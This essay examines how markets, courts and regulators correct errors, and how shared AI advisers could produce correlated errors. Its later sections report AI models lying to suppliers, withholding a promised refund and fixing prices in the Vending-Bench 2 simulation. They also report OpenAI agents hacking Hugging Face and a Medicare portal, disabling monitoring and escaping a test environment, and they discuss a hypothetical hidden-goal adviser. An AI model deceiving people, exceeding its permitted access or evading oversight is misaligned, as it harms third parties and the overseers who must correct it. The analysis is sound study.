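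Companies rarely move factories between states, but they can easily move their legal home. In January 2024 a Delaware judge cancelled Elon Musk's pay package at Tesla, and that June Tesla's shareholders voted to make it a Texas company. Other companies left or talked of leaving. In March 2025 Delaware made it harder for shareholders to sue directors and controlling owners. The threat of departures had changed Delaware's policy within 14 months of the ruling, but it is doubtful that this corrected an error, because the new law weakened one of the checks on companies.

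People who leave a place also stop voting there. That place may lose the people who would have pressed for improvement, as in Hirschman's example of the Nigerian railways.

### What these pressures miss

Lenders care about repayment and inflation, so they have no reason to object to an unjust law or a failing school system unless it threatens one of these. The American government borrowed cheaply throughout the Iraq War. Lenders can also miss errors that matter to them. For most of the years between 2002 and 2007, Greece paid less than half a percentage point more than Germany on ten-year debt, while its governments under-reported their deficits. Greek yields rose steeply only after a new government more than doubled the official estimate of the deficit in October 2009. Demsetz's condition that a firm suffers quickly "once it is discovered" applies to governments too.

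Courts judge whether a policy is lawful, not whether it is wise. In the tariff case, Chief Justice John Roberts wrote, for himself and two other justices, "We claim no special competence in matters of economics or foreign affairs." If Congress had clearly authorised the same tariffs, the challengers would probably have lost, however much harm the tariffs did. Courts also must wait for someone with a right to sue to bring a case.

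A determined government can weaken the checks that bond markets and courts place on it. In Turkey, President Erdoğan dismissed three central bank governors between 2019 and 2021, and the authorities later made banks hold more government bonds. During 2022, yields on those bonds fell while inflation passed 80%, so the government no longer had rising borrowing costs as a warning. In 2012, Hungary lowered the retirement age for judges from 70 to 62, forcing out more than 200. The European Union's highest court ruled against the change within a year, but few of the judges returned to their old posts.

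### How much of a firm's correction comes from the state

Public bodies also do some of the correcting that people credit to markets. Regulators exposed Volkswagen's emissions fraud and prosecutors punished it. In 2023 a state motor vehicle department suspended the permits of the driverless-car company Cruise. Higgs used this kind of agency as his example of an organisation that escapes correction.

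Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales (2010) studied who exposed frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Industry regulators and similar public bodies exposed about 13% of the cases and the SEC about 7%, so the state exposed roughly a fifth. Employees exposed 17%. Shareholders and lenders, who had money at stake, exposed very few. These figures cover only frauds that came to light. The state's share is probably lower for ordinary business mistakes, because fraud is unusually hard for investors to see.

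Pressures on companies that look purely private also depend on the state. A lender can force a company into bankruptcy only through a court, and a corporate raider relies on securities law to learn what a company earns. Overloaded courts were also one reason well-run textile firms in India did not expand and drive out the badly run ones.

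## When rival firms take advice from the same AI

Competition can remove a badly run firm only if some rival is run better. Sharing an AI adviser may erase this difference between firms by causing correlated errors, which are mistakes that many organisations make at once because they rely on the same source.

Suppose 100 firms of equal size face the same difficult decision, and each has a 20% chance of getting it wrong. If they decide independently, about 20 will get it wrong, and the other 80 or so can take their customers. Now suppose all 100 follow the same AI adviser, which is also wrong 20% of the time. The average number of errors is still 20, but there is an 80% chance that no firm gets it wrong and a 20% chance that all of them do. In the second case, no firm gains customers from the others, because they have all made the same mistake.

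In a middle case, 60 firms follow the adviser and 40 decide for themselves. About 8 of those 40 err whatever the adviser does.

| Firms that follow the adviser | Errors when it is right (80% of the time) | Errors when it is wrong (20% of the time) | Average errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 60 | 8 | 68 | 20 |
| 100 | 0 | 100 | 20 |

In the middle case, 32 sound firms remain when the adviser is wrong. They would have to triple in size to serve the whole market, whereas 80 sound firms would have to grow by only a quarter. If sound firms grow 10 percentage points a year faster than the others, the market-share formula for selection implies that the erring firms would take about 8 years to fall from 20% of the market to 10%, but about 30 years to fall from 68% to 10%. If all 100 firms err, their growth rates don't differ, so selection doesn't change their market shares.

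A shared adviser might still be worth having if it errs less often than the firms would. Suppose that 20 of 100 firms would err on their own and that each isolated error would last five years, for a total of 100 years of error. If all 100 firms instead follow an adviser that is wrong 10% of the time, they make 10 errors on average, but the total is still 100 years if each error lasts ten. The adviser therefore does more harm than separate decisions would if its errors last more than twice as long.

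Errors that rival firms share could easily last longer than one firm's own errors, because they are harder to notice. Investors detect a bad strategy sooner when they compare a company with its rivals, but this does not work if the rivals have the same strategy. A sensible board would blame the poor results on the industry and keep its chief executive. Boards tend to dismiss chief executives for industry-wide slumps anyway, which might help here, but the replacement may consult the same AI.

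### How alike the advice is

Romasanta, Thomas and Levina (2026) tested the strategic advice of language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, by asking them to choose between opposing strategies in seven common business dilemmas. The *Harvard Business Review* published the results in March 2026 as *Researchers Asked LLMs for Strategic Advice. They Got "Trendslop" in Return*. According to Rogelberg (2026), in *Meet ‘trendslop,’ the new, AI-fueled scourge of workplace consultants everywhere*, they tested seven models, including GPT-5, Claude, Gemini and Grok, in 15,000 simulations.

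Although the companies' situations differed, the models mostly favored differentiation (selling something distinctive) over commoditization (selling a standard product), using technology to help workers over automating their jobs, and long-term over short-term goals. Levina writes in her own summary that the models "almost uniformly select the same trendy strategies, regardless of context". Better prompts and more information about the company had only a limited effect. ChatGPT sometimes recommended both strategies instead of choosing one, but the researchers warn that hybrid strategies tend to lack focus.

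Seven two-way choices allow 128 combinations. If every firm in an industry took the side that the models usually favour, they would all end up with the same combination. But these choices are broad, and two firms that both differentiate can do so in quite different ways. The study also measured how uniform the advice was, not how often it was wrong, and some of that advice, such as favouring long-term goals, may well suit most companies.

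The researchers think the models respond to the associations words have in the training text, where "augmentation" sounds progressive and "commoditization" sounds outdated. *Mean Articulation Machines* (McBride, 2026) similarly attributes language models' successes and failures in general to their sensitivity to how often things appear in that text. If this is right, an unusual strategy would be at a disadvantage even when it suits a particular company.

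Some evidence suggests that models from different developers also resemble one another in the details. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) asked models for a short description of a range of slim iPhone cases with bold designs. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, from rival companies, both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our" and "with bold, eye-catching". Across 100 open-ended requests, different models' answers to the same request had average similarity scores of 71% to 82% on a measure that compares the meaning of texts, while randomly paired answers scored 10% to 20%.

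That last comparison exaggerates the effect, because the random pairs mostly answered different questions. Any two copywriters describing iPhone cases would also write fairly similar texts. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) made this objection in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* They concluded that much of the similarity came from answering the same prompt, though some remained in a fairer comparison. They also found that users can get more varied answers by changing the prompt. Jiang and colleagues now describe the random pairs as a reference point, not a matched baseline.

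Similar answers matter for competition mainly when they are wrong. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) looked only at questions that two models both got wrong, and measured how often they gave the same wrong answer. On a set of multiple-choice questions answered by 71 models, pairs did so about 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. On a larger set with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did more accurate models, even from different companies. If that pattern continues, better models will make fewer mistakes, but a larger proportion of them will be shared.

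A cautious executive who asks several models and takes the majority view may not get better advice. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, a 2026 benchmark, reports that models which got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model had the right answer to 98.4% of the questions, but the majority vote did not always select it.

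People also fall for attractive wrong answers, so these figures don't show that models err together more than human experts do. Similar outputs also don't always lead to similar behaviour. In *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026), people discussed dilemmas with a language model and then wrote their own advice. They borrowed words from the model they had talked to, but the researchers detected no convergence between different people's advice, because the influence depended on the particular conversation. Executives who talk through a decision at length with a model may likewise make more varied choices than those who ask it to choose for them.

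### Why firms would share an adviser anyway

*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) showed that each firm can have good reason to use a shared adviser that makes them all worse off. In its model, two firms, in random order, each hire one person from the same pool. A firm can rely on its own recruiters, whose mistakes are independent of the other firm's, or on an algorithm that is more accurate but gives both firms the same ranking.

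Suppose there are three candidates, one excellent and two unsuitable. A firm's recruiters rank the excellent candidate first 60% of the time, and the algorithm does so 70% of the time. Otherwise she is equally likely to come second or third. The table gives a firm's chance of hiring her.

| | Rival uses its own recruiters | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its own recruiters | 44% | 40.5% |
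| Firm uses the algorithm | 50.5% | 42.5% |

Each firm does better with the algorithm whatever its rival does, so both adopt it. Each then has a 42.5% chance of hiring the excellent candidate, down from 44% when both used recruiters. The loss arises when the firm that hires first overlooks her. A rival using the same ranking then finds her only half the time, compared with 70% if its recruiters had assessed the candidates afresh.

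Competition can't correct this error. If one firm goes back to its own recruiters while its rival keeps the algorithm, its chance of hiring the excellent candidate falls to 40.5%, so a firm loses by restoring some variety. But the algorithm does harm only if its advantage over the recruiters is small. If it ranked the excellent candidate top 80% of the time, one of the two firms would hire her in 90% of cases, compared with 88% when both used recruiters.

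Later work is less worried about shared algorithms. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates how much overall welfare a hiring market can lose when firms act on advice in their own interest, and concludes that the risk does not seem grave in the kind of market it models. Raghavan returned to the subject with the philosopher Brian Hedden in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026), which argues that most objections to shared algorithms are weaker than they look. For example, a shared algorithm does not leave more people unemployed if the number of jobs stays the same.

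Hedden and Raghavan accept the objection that several different algorithms of equal quality contain more information than one and are more likely to give an unusual candidate a chance. This matters a lot for market selection, which, as Alchian described it, depends on firms trying different things. If every firm receives the same sensible advice, nobody may try the strange idea that would have worked better. Hedden and Raghavan point out that a single system could combine many algorithms and perform at least as well as the algorithms would separately, but they doubt that building one is practical.

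### How far executives use AI advice

Shared AI advice matters little if executives ignore it. In the IBM Institute for Business Value's *Rewiring the C-suite* (2026), 64% of chief executives said they were comfortable making major strategic decisions based on AI-generated input. The institute surveyed 2,000 chief executives and leaders in equivalent posts between February and April 2026. Their organisations had a median annual revenue or budget of $5.8 billion.

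Executives can be comfortable with AI input without following it. In its report, IBM, which sells AI systems and advice about them, contrasts the 64% with a 2025 survey in which 62% of chief executives said generative AI was too risky for their core business functions, and calls the change a significant shift in mindset. But the two survey questions were different, and someone could easily answer yes to both.

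Chief executives also told IBM that AI already makes 25% of operational decisions without human intervention, such as updating prices or rerouting shipments, and that they expect it to make 48% by 2030. Their earlier forecasts are a reason for caution about the 2030 figure. In 2024 nearly half expected growth to be the main result of their AI investments in 2026, but in 2026 only 10% said it was, though IBM had by then changed its definition of advanced AI.

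Another vendor's survey emphasises distrust. Dataiku, which sells software for building and controlling AI systems, commissioned a poll of 900 chief executives. Its *Global AI Confessions Report* (2026) describes many of them as not fully trusting or controlling the AI that informs their critical decisions. According to Fair Play Talks, 80% said they question or challenge AI outputs, and AI influences more than 40 business-critical decisions per chief executive each year. Each vendor's result suits its products, but both could be true, because an executive can be comfortable with AI input and still challenge it.

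Boards seem to be further behind. *AI in the Boardroom* (Chandler, 2026) reports on a survey of just over 400 directors and executives by Board Intelligence, which sells boardroom software. About half said their boards were discussing which parts of decision-making to delegate to AI, but a senior director at Board Intelligence says most boards are unwilling to delegate strategy or mergers. Chandler found few companies that admit to using AI in board decisions. Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi state fund, has an AI member on its investment committee, and Lloyds Banking Group uses AI to analyse and summarise documents before meetings. Even a summary can influence a decision if directors read it instead of the 200 pages it summarises.

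Judging by these surveys, many executives probably see AI output before they make important decisions. The surveys can't show how often that output changes their decisions, or whether rival firms received the same advice. To find out, researchers would have to compare the decisions of firms that use the same model with those of similar firms that don't.

### Fashions, private data and firms that abstain

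Business fashions spread among competitors long before chatbots existed. Consultants sell the same ideas to rival firms, and business schools teach them to those firms' future executives. Boards can also get carried away without any AI advice. In *Split Decisions* (2026), a survey of 351 chief executives and 274 board members by the consultancy BCG, about 60% of the chief executives thought their boards were rushing to adopt AI, and over half wanted boards to distinguish better between headlines and reality.

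So the example overstates what shared AI advice would change, because real firms don't decide independently as its 100 firms do. Shared AI advice may still make firms more alike than consultants do. Kim and colleagues cite a study by Wenger and Kenett (2025), which found that language models' responses to creative tasks resemble one another much more than people's do. This doesn't show that the same holds for strategy, but giving the seven dilemmas to human consultants would be a fairly easy way to find out.

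How fast a practice spreads also matters. Suppose that in an industry of 100 firms, ten more adopt a bad practice each year, and its effects take three years to show. About 30 firms will have adopted it by the time the other 70 can learn from the results. If cheap AI advice persuades all 100 to adopt it in the first year, no firm can learn from another's results before adopting it.

Private data should make the advice more varied, since each firm's model can use cost and customer data that its rivals' models lack. This is convincing for decisions such as how much stock to order, where the data largely determine the answer, but less so for strategy, because Romasanta and colleagues found that extra company context made little difference. A model trained on years of a firm's records might do better than one given a few paragraphs about it. In IBM's survey, 39% of chief executives said their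 organisations mainly used general-purpose models, and they expected that share to fall to 13% by 2030. But customised models often share a base, and in Kim and colleagues' larger dataset, models with the same base architecture agreed on wrong answers about 8 percentage points more often.

Firms that refuse to use the adviser would provide the best protection, like the 32 sound firms in the example. But if the adviser is wrong 10% of the time and independent firms 20% of the time, the adviser's users will usually do better, and competition may gradually remove the independent firms before the adviser makes a serious mistake.

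Some firms do have a reason to differ from their rivals. Two companies that launch the same product have to share its customers, while a company with a different but slightly worse idea may have no competition. Kim and colleagues describe a 2024 model by Raghavan in which a firm may prefer a less accurate language model because its competitors use another one. Variety is therefore more likely to survive in product design than in areas such as accounting or safety testing, where being different attracts no customers.

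### When the developer fixes the fault

The best argument for a shared adviser is that its developer can correct a fault for every customer at once. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users excessively, a serious fault in an adviser. Users complained, and OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days after releasing it. By comparison, Coca-Cola took 79 days to bring back its old formula, and the British government took 24 days to abandon most of its mini-budget.

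A shared adviser can also make faults easier to find. Hedden and Raghavan argue that discrimination in hiring may be easier to detect and remove when a single algorithm's ranking determines the outcomes. In principle, the same should be true of bad business advice. In the earlier example of quarterly reporting, investors needed 36 quarters to detect a strategy that cost one company one point of profit margin. If 36 unrelated companies followed the same bad advice and someone pooled their results, one quarter could be enough to detect the problem.

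But someone has to know which companies followed the advice and what their margins would have been without it. The developer usually sees the conversations but not the companies' accounts. The flattery was easy to correct for much the same reasons as New Coke. Users noticed it immediately and knew where it came from, and OpenAI still had the previous version. A model that recommends fashionable strategies may get no complaints, because its users like the advice and won't know the results for years.

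The developer may also have little reason to look for bias in its model. *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) examines whether models favour AI when people ask what to invest in, what to study or which job to pursue. One of its tests asks models to estimate a job's salary and changes only the job's title, from a non-AI role to an AI role or the reverse. If models did favour AI, a developer would lose sales by correcting them.

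Even a quick correction to a model can't undo a merger or reopen a factory, and it won't reach companies that run their own downloaded copy. It also fixes only one developer's model, whereas Romasanta and colleagues found much the same preferences in seven models. And because an update reaches every customer at once, it can introduce a correlated error as quickly as it can remove one.

### Governments that use the same adviser

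A country has only one government at a time, so it doesn't have many sound rivals ready to take over. Elections depend on less variety than competition between firms does, mainly the difference between the government and the opposition. If both parties develop their economic policies with the same model, voters can replace the government and still get the same mistake. Firms have more variety to lose, so shared advice could narrow any advantage they have over governments in how quickly they are corrected.

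The government leaders in IBM's survey ranked modernising AI and other technology among their top priorities. If many countries followed the same bad AI advice, their economies would do badly together, and voters who judge their government against its neighbours would see little wrong. Voters who ask a chatbot how the government has performed could also pick up a shared bias, and errors that voters share don't cancel out in an election.

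The most worrying case is a regulator that uses the same model as the companies it regulates. Suppose a bank's model misses 10% of the serious faults in its loans, and so does its regulator's model. If their misses are independent, only 1% of the faults get past both. If the regulator's model misses half of the faults that the bank's model missed, 5% get past both. If the bank and the regulator use the same model in the same way, all 10% get past both, and the regulator's check finds nothing that the bank's missed.

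Kim and colleagues tested something close to this by having one model mark another's answers. The marker gave less accurate models higher scores than they deserved, because it accepted wrong answers whenever it had made the same mistake. It often inflated scores even more for models from its own developer. A court could face a similar problem if the lawyers on both sides and the judge's clerk all consult models that make the same mistake about the law.

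Using a different company's model would help the regulator somewhat, but good models tend to make the same mistakes whoever develops them. A different kind of check would help more. Volkswagen's diesel cars passed the standard laboratory test, but researchers uncovered the excess emissions by measuring their exhaust on the road.

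## When customers and investors cannot see an AI-caused error

In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor predict that market pressure will lead companies to keep people in charge of AI, because poorly controlled AI will make too many errors to be worth using. They also expect companies to try a system on minor tasks before trusting it with important ones. If a robot ignored traffic laws when told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible, its owner would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone let it run a factory.

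They allow for exceptions. Competing companies may deploy unsafe systems because they fear losing to a rival that does. This happened with American steamboats, mines and meatpacking plants, whose owners could leave other people to suffer the consequences of poor safety. A very large company might also do catastrophic damage before it went out of business. Even an obscure company could cause a disaster if its AI system escaped and copied itself, though Narayanan and Kapoor consider this risk speculative.

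The exception for costs that fall on others probably covers the most cases. Under the earlier detection calculation, investors need nine years to detect an error that costs a company one point of profit margin. They will never detect an error from quarterly reports if it costs the company nothing, and an error that raises profit makes the company look well run.

### Cruise and Waymo

Narayanan and Kapoor support their prediction with the example of self-driving cars. Waymo was cautious and leads the industry, while General Motors' subsidiary Cruise was more aggressive and failed. They believe that Cruise's poor safety helped cause its failure and that regulation played "a small but helpful role", though the dates suggest that regulation played a larger one.

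On 2 October 2023, another vehicle hit a pedestrian in San Francisco, and she fell into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The car braked hard, ran over her and stopped. It then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. According to the California DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023), Cruise met officials the next day and showed them a video that ended at the first stop. The department learned about the second movement from another government agency and received the full video on 13 October. Cruise said it had shared the footage promptly.

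On 24 October, 22 days after the crash, the department suspended Cruise's permits to run a commercial service and to test cars without a driver. The suspension had no end date, according to the California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023), but Cruise could still test cars with a safety driver. Cruise then halted its driverless cars across the country.

GM kept paying for Cruise for another 413 days, until it announced on 10 December 2024 that it would stop funding the robotaxi business. It cited the time and money the business needed and the increasingly competitive market (GM, 2024). Cruise had more than $10 billion in operating losses on less than $500 million of revenue since 2016, according to Silicon UK's *GM Kills Cruise Robotaxi Business, After Funding Is Pulled*. Meanwhile, Waymo was expanding into more cities.

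A public agency took Cruise's cars off the road, and its owner, GM, closed the business more than a year later. Passengers had little reason to act first, because the car had injured a pedestrian, not a passenger. The two corrections are hard to separate completely. Narayanan and Kapoor say losing its licence was a big part of why Cruise fell behind Waymo, but GM might have given up on such an expensive business anyway.

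Not all public agencies responded well either. According to *City Attorney statement on DMV suspension of Cruise autonomous vehicles* (San Francisco City Attorney, 2023), San Francisco had asked another state regulator to impose safety requirements before letting driverless services expand. After the suspension, the city was still asking that regulator to reverse the expansion.

A car crash is also unusually easy to trace to its cause. Narayanan and Kapoor contrast it with social media, where researchers still dispute how much harm recommendation algorithms do. They concede that market forces have arguably failed there and that regulators have been slow. An AI's influence on a company's strategy seems closer to the social media case, since outsiders may not know the company used an AI adviser.

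### Cuts that no contract forbids

Economists studied unseen quality long before companies used AI advisers. In *The Proper Scope of Government*, Oliver Hart, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny (1997) asked when a government should provide a service itself and when it should hire a private company. Their model assumes that no contract can specify every aspect of quality. A prison contract, for example, can fix the number of guards but not how patiently they handle a fight.

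In the model, a provider spends *e* on finding ways to cut costs. This saves *c*(*e*) but lowers quality by an amount worth *b*(*e*) to the people who use the service. The best level of spending for society is the one at which the last dollar spent saves a dollar more than the harm it does, or

*c*′(*e*) − *b*′(*e*) = 1.

A private owner can make any cut the contract doesn't forbid. The owner keeps the whole saving and bears none of the harm, so they keep spending on finding cuts until another dollar spent saves only a dollar (*c*′(*e*) = 1), which is too much once the harm is counted. A public manager needs the government's approval for a cut, and the government takes the harm into account. But the manager gets only a small share of any saving, so they have little reason to look for one.

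Suppose *c*(*e*) = 4√*e* and *b*(*e*) = 3√*e*, in millions of dollars. In the last row of the table, AI halves the cost of finding savings.

| | Spent on finding cuts | Saved | Harm to users | Net gain to society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best for society | 0.25 | 2 | 1.5 | 0.25 |
| Public manager who gets a quarter of the net gain | 0.02 | 0.5 | 0.38 | 0.11 |
| Private owner | 4 | 8 | 6 | −2 |
| Private owner with AI | 8 | 16 | 12 | −4 |

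In this example, the AI doubles the damage by finding exactly the savings the owner wanted, without being mistaken or misaligned. It could also make it easier to find ways to improve the service, and private owners do better at improving it. In the model, they keep half the value of an improvement because they can bargain with the government for a higher price, while public managers get less. Hart and colleagues therefore favour private provision where improvements matter a lot, or where customers can judge quality and go elsewhere, which prisoners can't do.

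Nursing homes are a harder test of the theory, because patients and their families have some choice. Atul Gupta, Sabrina Howell, Constantine Yannelis and colleagues (2024), in *Owner Incentives and Performance in Healthcare*, studied what happened when private-equity firms bought American nursing homes. These firms buy companies with investors' money, usually to sell them at a profit a few years later, so they have strong reasons to cut costs.

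Gupta and colleagues estimated that private-equity ownership of nursing homes raised the death rate of short-stay patients by about 11%. Nurse staffing and compliance with care standards also declined. A simple comparison of death rates would have understated the effect on mortality, because private-equity homes took in healthier patients. Gupta and colleagues instead used the distance from each patient's address to the nearest homes of each kind. People tend to choose a home nearby, and living near a private-equity home should have little to do with how ill they are.

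The estimate applies to patients whose choice of home depended on distance, and it can't be extended to every profit-seeking owner. But these homes had competitors, and government inspectors visited them. A family choosing a home for a few weeks can't learn its death rate by seeing the lobby and meeting the staff.

### Advisers that raise profit and do harm

Suppose an AI adviser recommends tighter schedules to a haulage company. The company saves $3 million a year, but its tired drivers cause $5 million of extra harm to other road users. The company pays for $1 million of that harm through higher insurance premiums, so its profit rises by $2 million. Customers get cheaper deliveries, shareholders are pleased, and rivals who ask for advice may copy the schedules. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls this kind of gap between the harm a company causes and the harm it pays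 for a typical market failure.

Insurers, courts and regulators could still correct the haulage company, because crashes leave evidence. If insurers realised that the schedules were to blame and charged the company the full $5 million, it would lose $2 million a year and drop the schedules. Correction would be much slower if the harm were spread thinly over many people or took years to appear.

A misaligned AI adviser could be even harder to correct. This risk is hypothetical, since nobody has documented a company whose AI adviser performed well for years while secretly pursuing other aims.

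Executives can't use good results to tell a sound AI adviser from a misaligned one that performs equally well. Suppose one adviser in 20 is misaligned. If misaligned advisers had a 50% chance of failing visibly each year and sound ones never failed, an adviser with ten good years would have only about a 1 in 19,000 chance of being misaligned. But if both kinds performed equally well, the chance would still be 1 in 20. Companies that used the misaligned adviser would grow as fast as the others, and executives would trust it with larger decisions because of its record.

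Narayanan and Kapoor regard deception by AI systems as an engineering problem. Developers can examine a system's internal workings, which a board can't do with a human chief executive, and can use other AI systems to help detect deception. This is a good reply if the checks work. But in October 2026 OpenAI reported that agents it used internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). It is somewhat reassuring that OpenAI found this out, but a customer who only bought the model's advice probably would not have. Any protection here comes from the developer's checks, not the adviser's business results.

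### What happened when AI ran a business

Experiments in which AI systems run businesses give some idea of which errors show up as losses. *AI Can (Mostly) Outperform Human CEOs*, a September 2024 article in the *Harvard Business Review* by Hamza Mudassir and colleagues, describes a simulation of the car industry played by 344 people and by GPT-4o, a model from that year. GPT-4o beat the best human players on most measures, including profit, but the simulation's virtual board dismissed it sooner. It had planned too narrowly for steady conditions and coped badly with sudden shocks, such as a collapse in demand during a pandemic. This error appeared in the results only once conditions changed. Models have improved a great deal since then, so the experiment is now mainly of historical interest.

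Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, tried the same thing with real money in 2025. It worked with Andon Labs, which tests AI systems, to let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The model sold metal cubes for less than they cost, gave discounts to almost anyone who asked, and passed up an offer of $100 for drinks that cost about $15. The shop's funds fell from $1,000 to less than $800, so anyone who looked at the accounts could see that something was wrong.

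Anthropic and Andon Labs then used newer models and better tools, and by December 2025 the shop had mostly stopped losing money, but the model still made legal mistakes. It was ready to agree to a contract to buy onions later at a fixed price, until someone pointed out that American law forbids such contracts. It also proposed hiring a security guard for less than California's minimum wage. Neither mistake would have reduced the shop's profit unless somebody had enforced the law.

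Andon Labs' simulated vending business, Vending-Bench 2, produced a clearer example in February 2026. Andon Labs told Claude Opus 4.6 to do whatever it took to end the year with as much money as possible. The model started with $500 and finished with about $8,017 on average, versus about $5,478 for the previous best model. It promised a customer a refund and then decided not to pay it, and it lied to suppliers to get better prices. In a version with competing machines, it persuaded the other AI managers to fix prices.

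A customer might notice a missing refund but is unlikely to sue over a few dollars, and few shoppers can detect a price agreement. The instruction invited ruthless behaviour, and the model may have realised it was in a simulation, so it might act differently in a real shop. The trials were also small and used different models and rules. Still, as the models got better at making money, they made fewer errors that lost money, while some of the errors that hurt other people were profitable.

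### Two intrusions in 2026

Two incidents in 2026 show how quickly outsiders notice and punish harm that AI systems do to third parties. In both, an OpenAI agent (a system that carries out tasks on its own) broke into someone else's computers during internal work. The agents were not advising executives, so the incidents don't show how often AI-steered decisions go wrong.

| | Hugging Face | Australian Medicare statistics portal |
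|---|---|---|
| Intrusion | 11 to 13 July | 19 June, Australian time (18 June in the United States) |
| First known to have noticed | Hugging Face, which disclosed it on 16 July | OpenAI, by 12 August |
| Source traced | OpenAI identified its agents on 20 July | OpenAI found the incident in its own records |
| Victim told | By 21 July | Email sent on 10 September, read on 11 September |
| Penalty | None by early December; California sued on 16 November | None by early December |

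Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, noticed the attack and announced it without knowing who was behind it. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation* (2026) reports that OpenAI said on 21 July that its unreleased models were responsible. That was ten days after the break-in began, compared with nine years for Volkswagen.

The penalty has been much slower. Hugging Face asked for the agents' full records and $100 million of computing power, but OpenAI had agreed to neither by 27 July, according to Constantin's *Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI* (2026). Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI, and the Pennsylvania Attorney General's announcement, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, says that 15 states demanded answers. California then sued, 126 days after the attack ended. Its attorney general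 blames a culture that puts growth and rapid development before safety, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified.

California wants a court to order changes and to make OpenAI give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. It also seeks $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. If a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, the two named defendants would owe $400,000 in total, a trivial sum for OpenAI. But a court could count violations differently, and none has yet ruled on whether OpenAI broke the law.

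OpenAI's customers don't appear to have left in significant numbers. The attack did not make ChatGPT any less useful to them, and the main victim was not a customer. Customers could also judge only the incidents they had heard about. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, California alleges in its complaint that OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of agents more than 80 times but had publicly reported only 27 of these incidents. Most of the 80 may have been minor, and the allegations remain unproven.

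The complaint alleges that another agent escaped its test environment on 20 September, after the first attack and after OpenAI had tightened its security. OpenAI detected the escape within minutes, but the training run continued for two more hours before people stepped in.

In the Medicare case, the affected agency did not notice the breach. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from emails and messages that the Australian government released to parliament. The agent was researching medical spending when it retrieved non-public files from a portal run by Services Australia, which is responsible for the public health insurance scheme. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, 54 days after the retrieval, after reviewing billions of past runs. OpenAI told the agency another 29 days later, in an email to an address meant for tip-offs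 from the public.

OpenAI had an earlier chance to disclose the breach when its chief executive, Sam Altman, met Australia's deputy prime minister on 1 September, but nobody raised it, according to Antena 3's *Culmea ironiei*, which relays reporting by Guardian Australia. An OpenAI executive later told a parliamentary hearing that the company should have informed those affected much sooner.

The government was also slow. Services Australia took almost 36 hours to read OpenAI's email about the breach, and the prime minister's office did not hear about it until nine days after the email was sent. SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese disclosed the breach to the public about two weeks after the email. He said there was no evidence that the agent had reached personal information. The apparent lack of serious harm may partly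 explain why nobody noticed sooner.

These incidents suggest that an AI system's actions can be easier to trace than a human conspiracy, because the developer keeps records of what its agents do. But the developer also controls those records. Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI* points out that companies currently decide for themselves whether to disclose such incidents. In November the Australian government accepted a review that would require them to report immediately and would create a regulator that could impose sanctions. It plans to introduce the law in 2027. OpenAI and Anthropic told parliament they would welcome mandatory reporting of break-ins by their agents.

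### Competition among the developers

If customers don't punish a developer for carelessness, competition may make it more careless. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies racing to build artificial general intelligence, AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of mental tasks. Each company divides its resources between speed, which raises its chance of finishing first, and safety, which lowers the risk of a catastrophe but slows the company down.

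When the same total resources are split among more companies, each puts a larger share into speed, so development gets faster and the winner's system is more likely to cause a catastrophe. Once there are enough companies, they race even though they expect building such a system to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explains in a Harris School of Public Policy article (2026) that a company would suffer from a catastrophe whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win.

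A simplified example with two companies and invented numbers shows why. Winning is worth 10, and each company loses 100 in a catastrophe. If one company races alone, the risk of catastrophe is 20%, so the other expects to lose 20 by staying out. If the other joins, it has an even chance of winning, and the risk rises to 22%. Its expected prize is 0.5 × 0.78 × 10, or 3.9, and its expected loss from catastrophe is 22, so it expects to lose 18.1 overall. It joins because 18.1 is less than 20, although both companies would be better off if neither raced.

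Each developer would happily stay out of the race if it could be sure that the other would too. A convincing promise to go slowly can therefore help in the model, and a developer might sincerely ask for regulation while spending billions on the race. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that restricting resources such as computing power can backfire when few companies are racing, because extra resources make each one safer. With many companies, extra resources make the outcome more dangerous. A cautious public project could reduce the risk by encouraging private developers to slow down.

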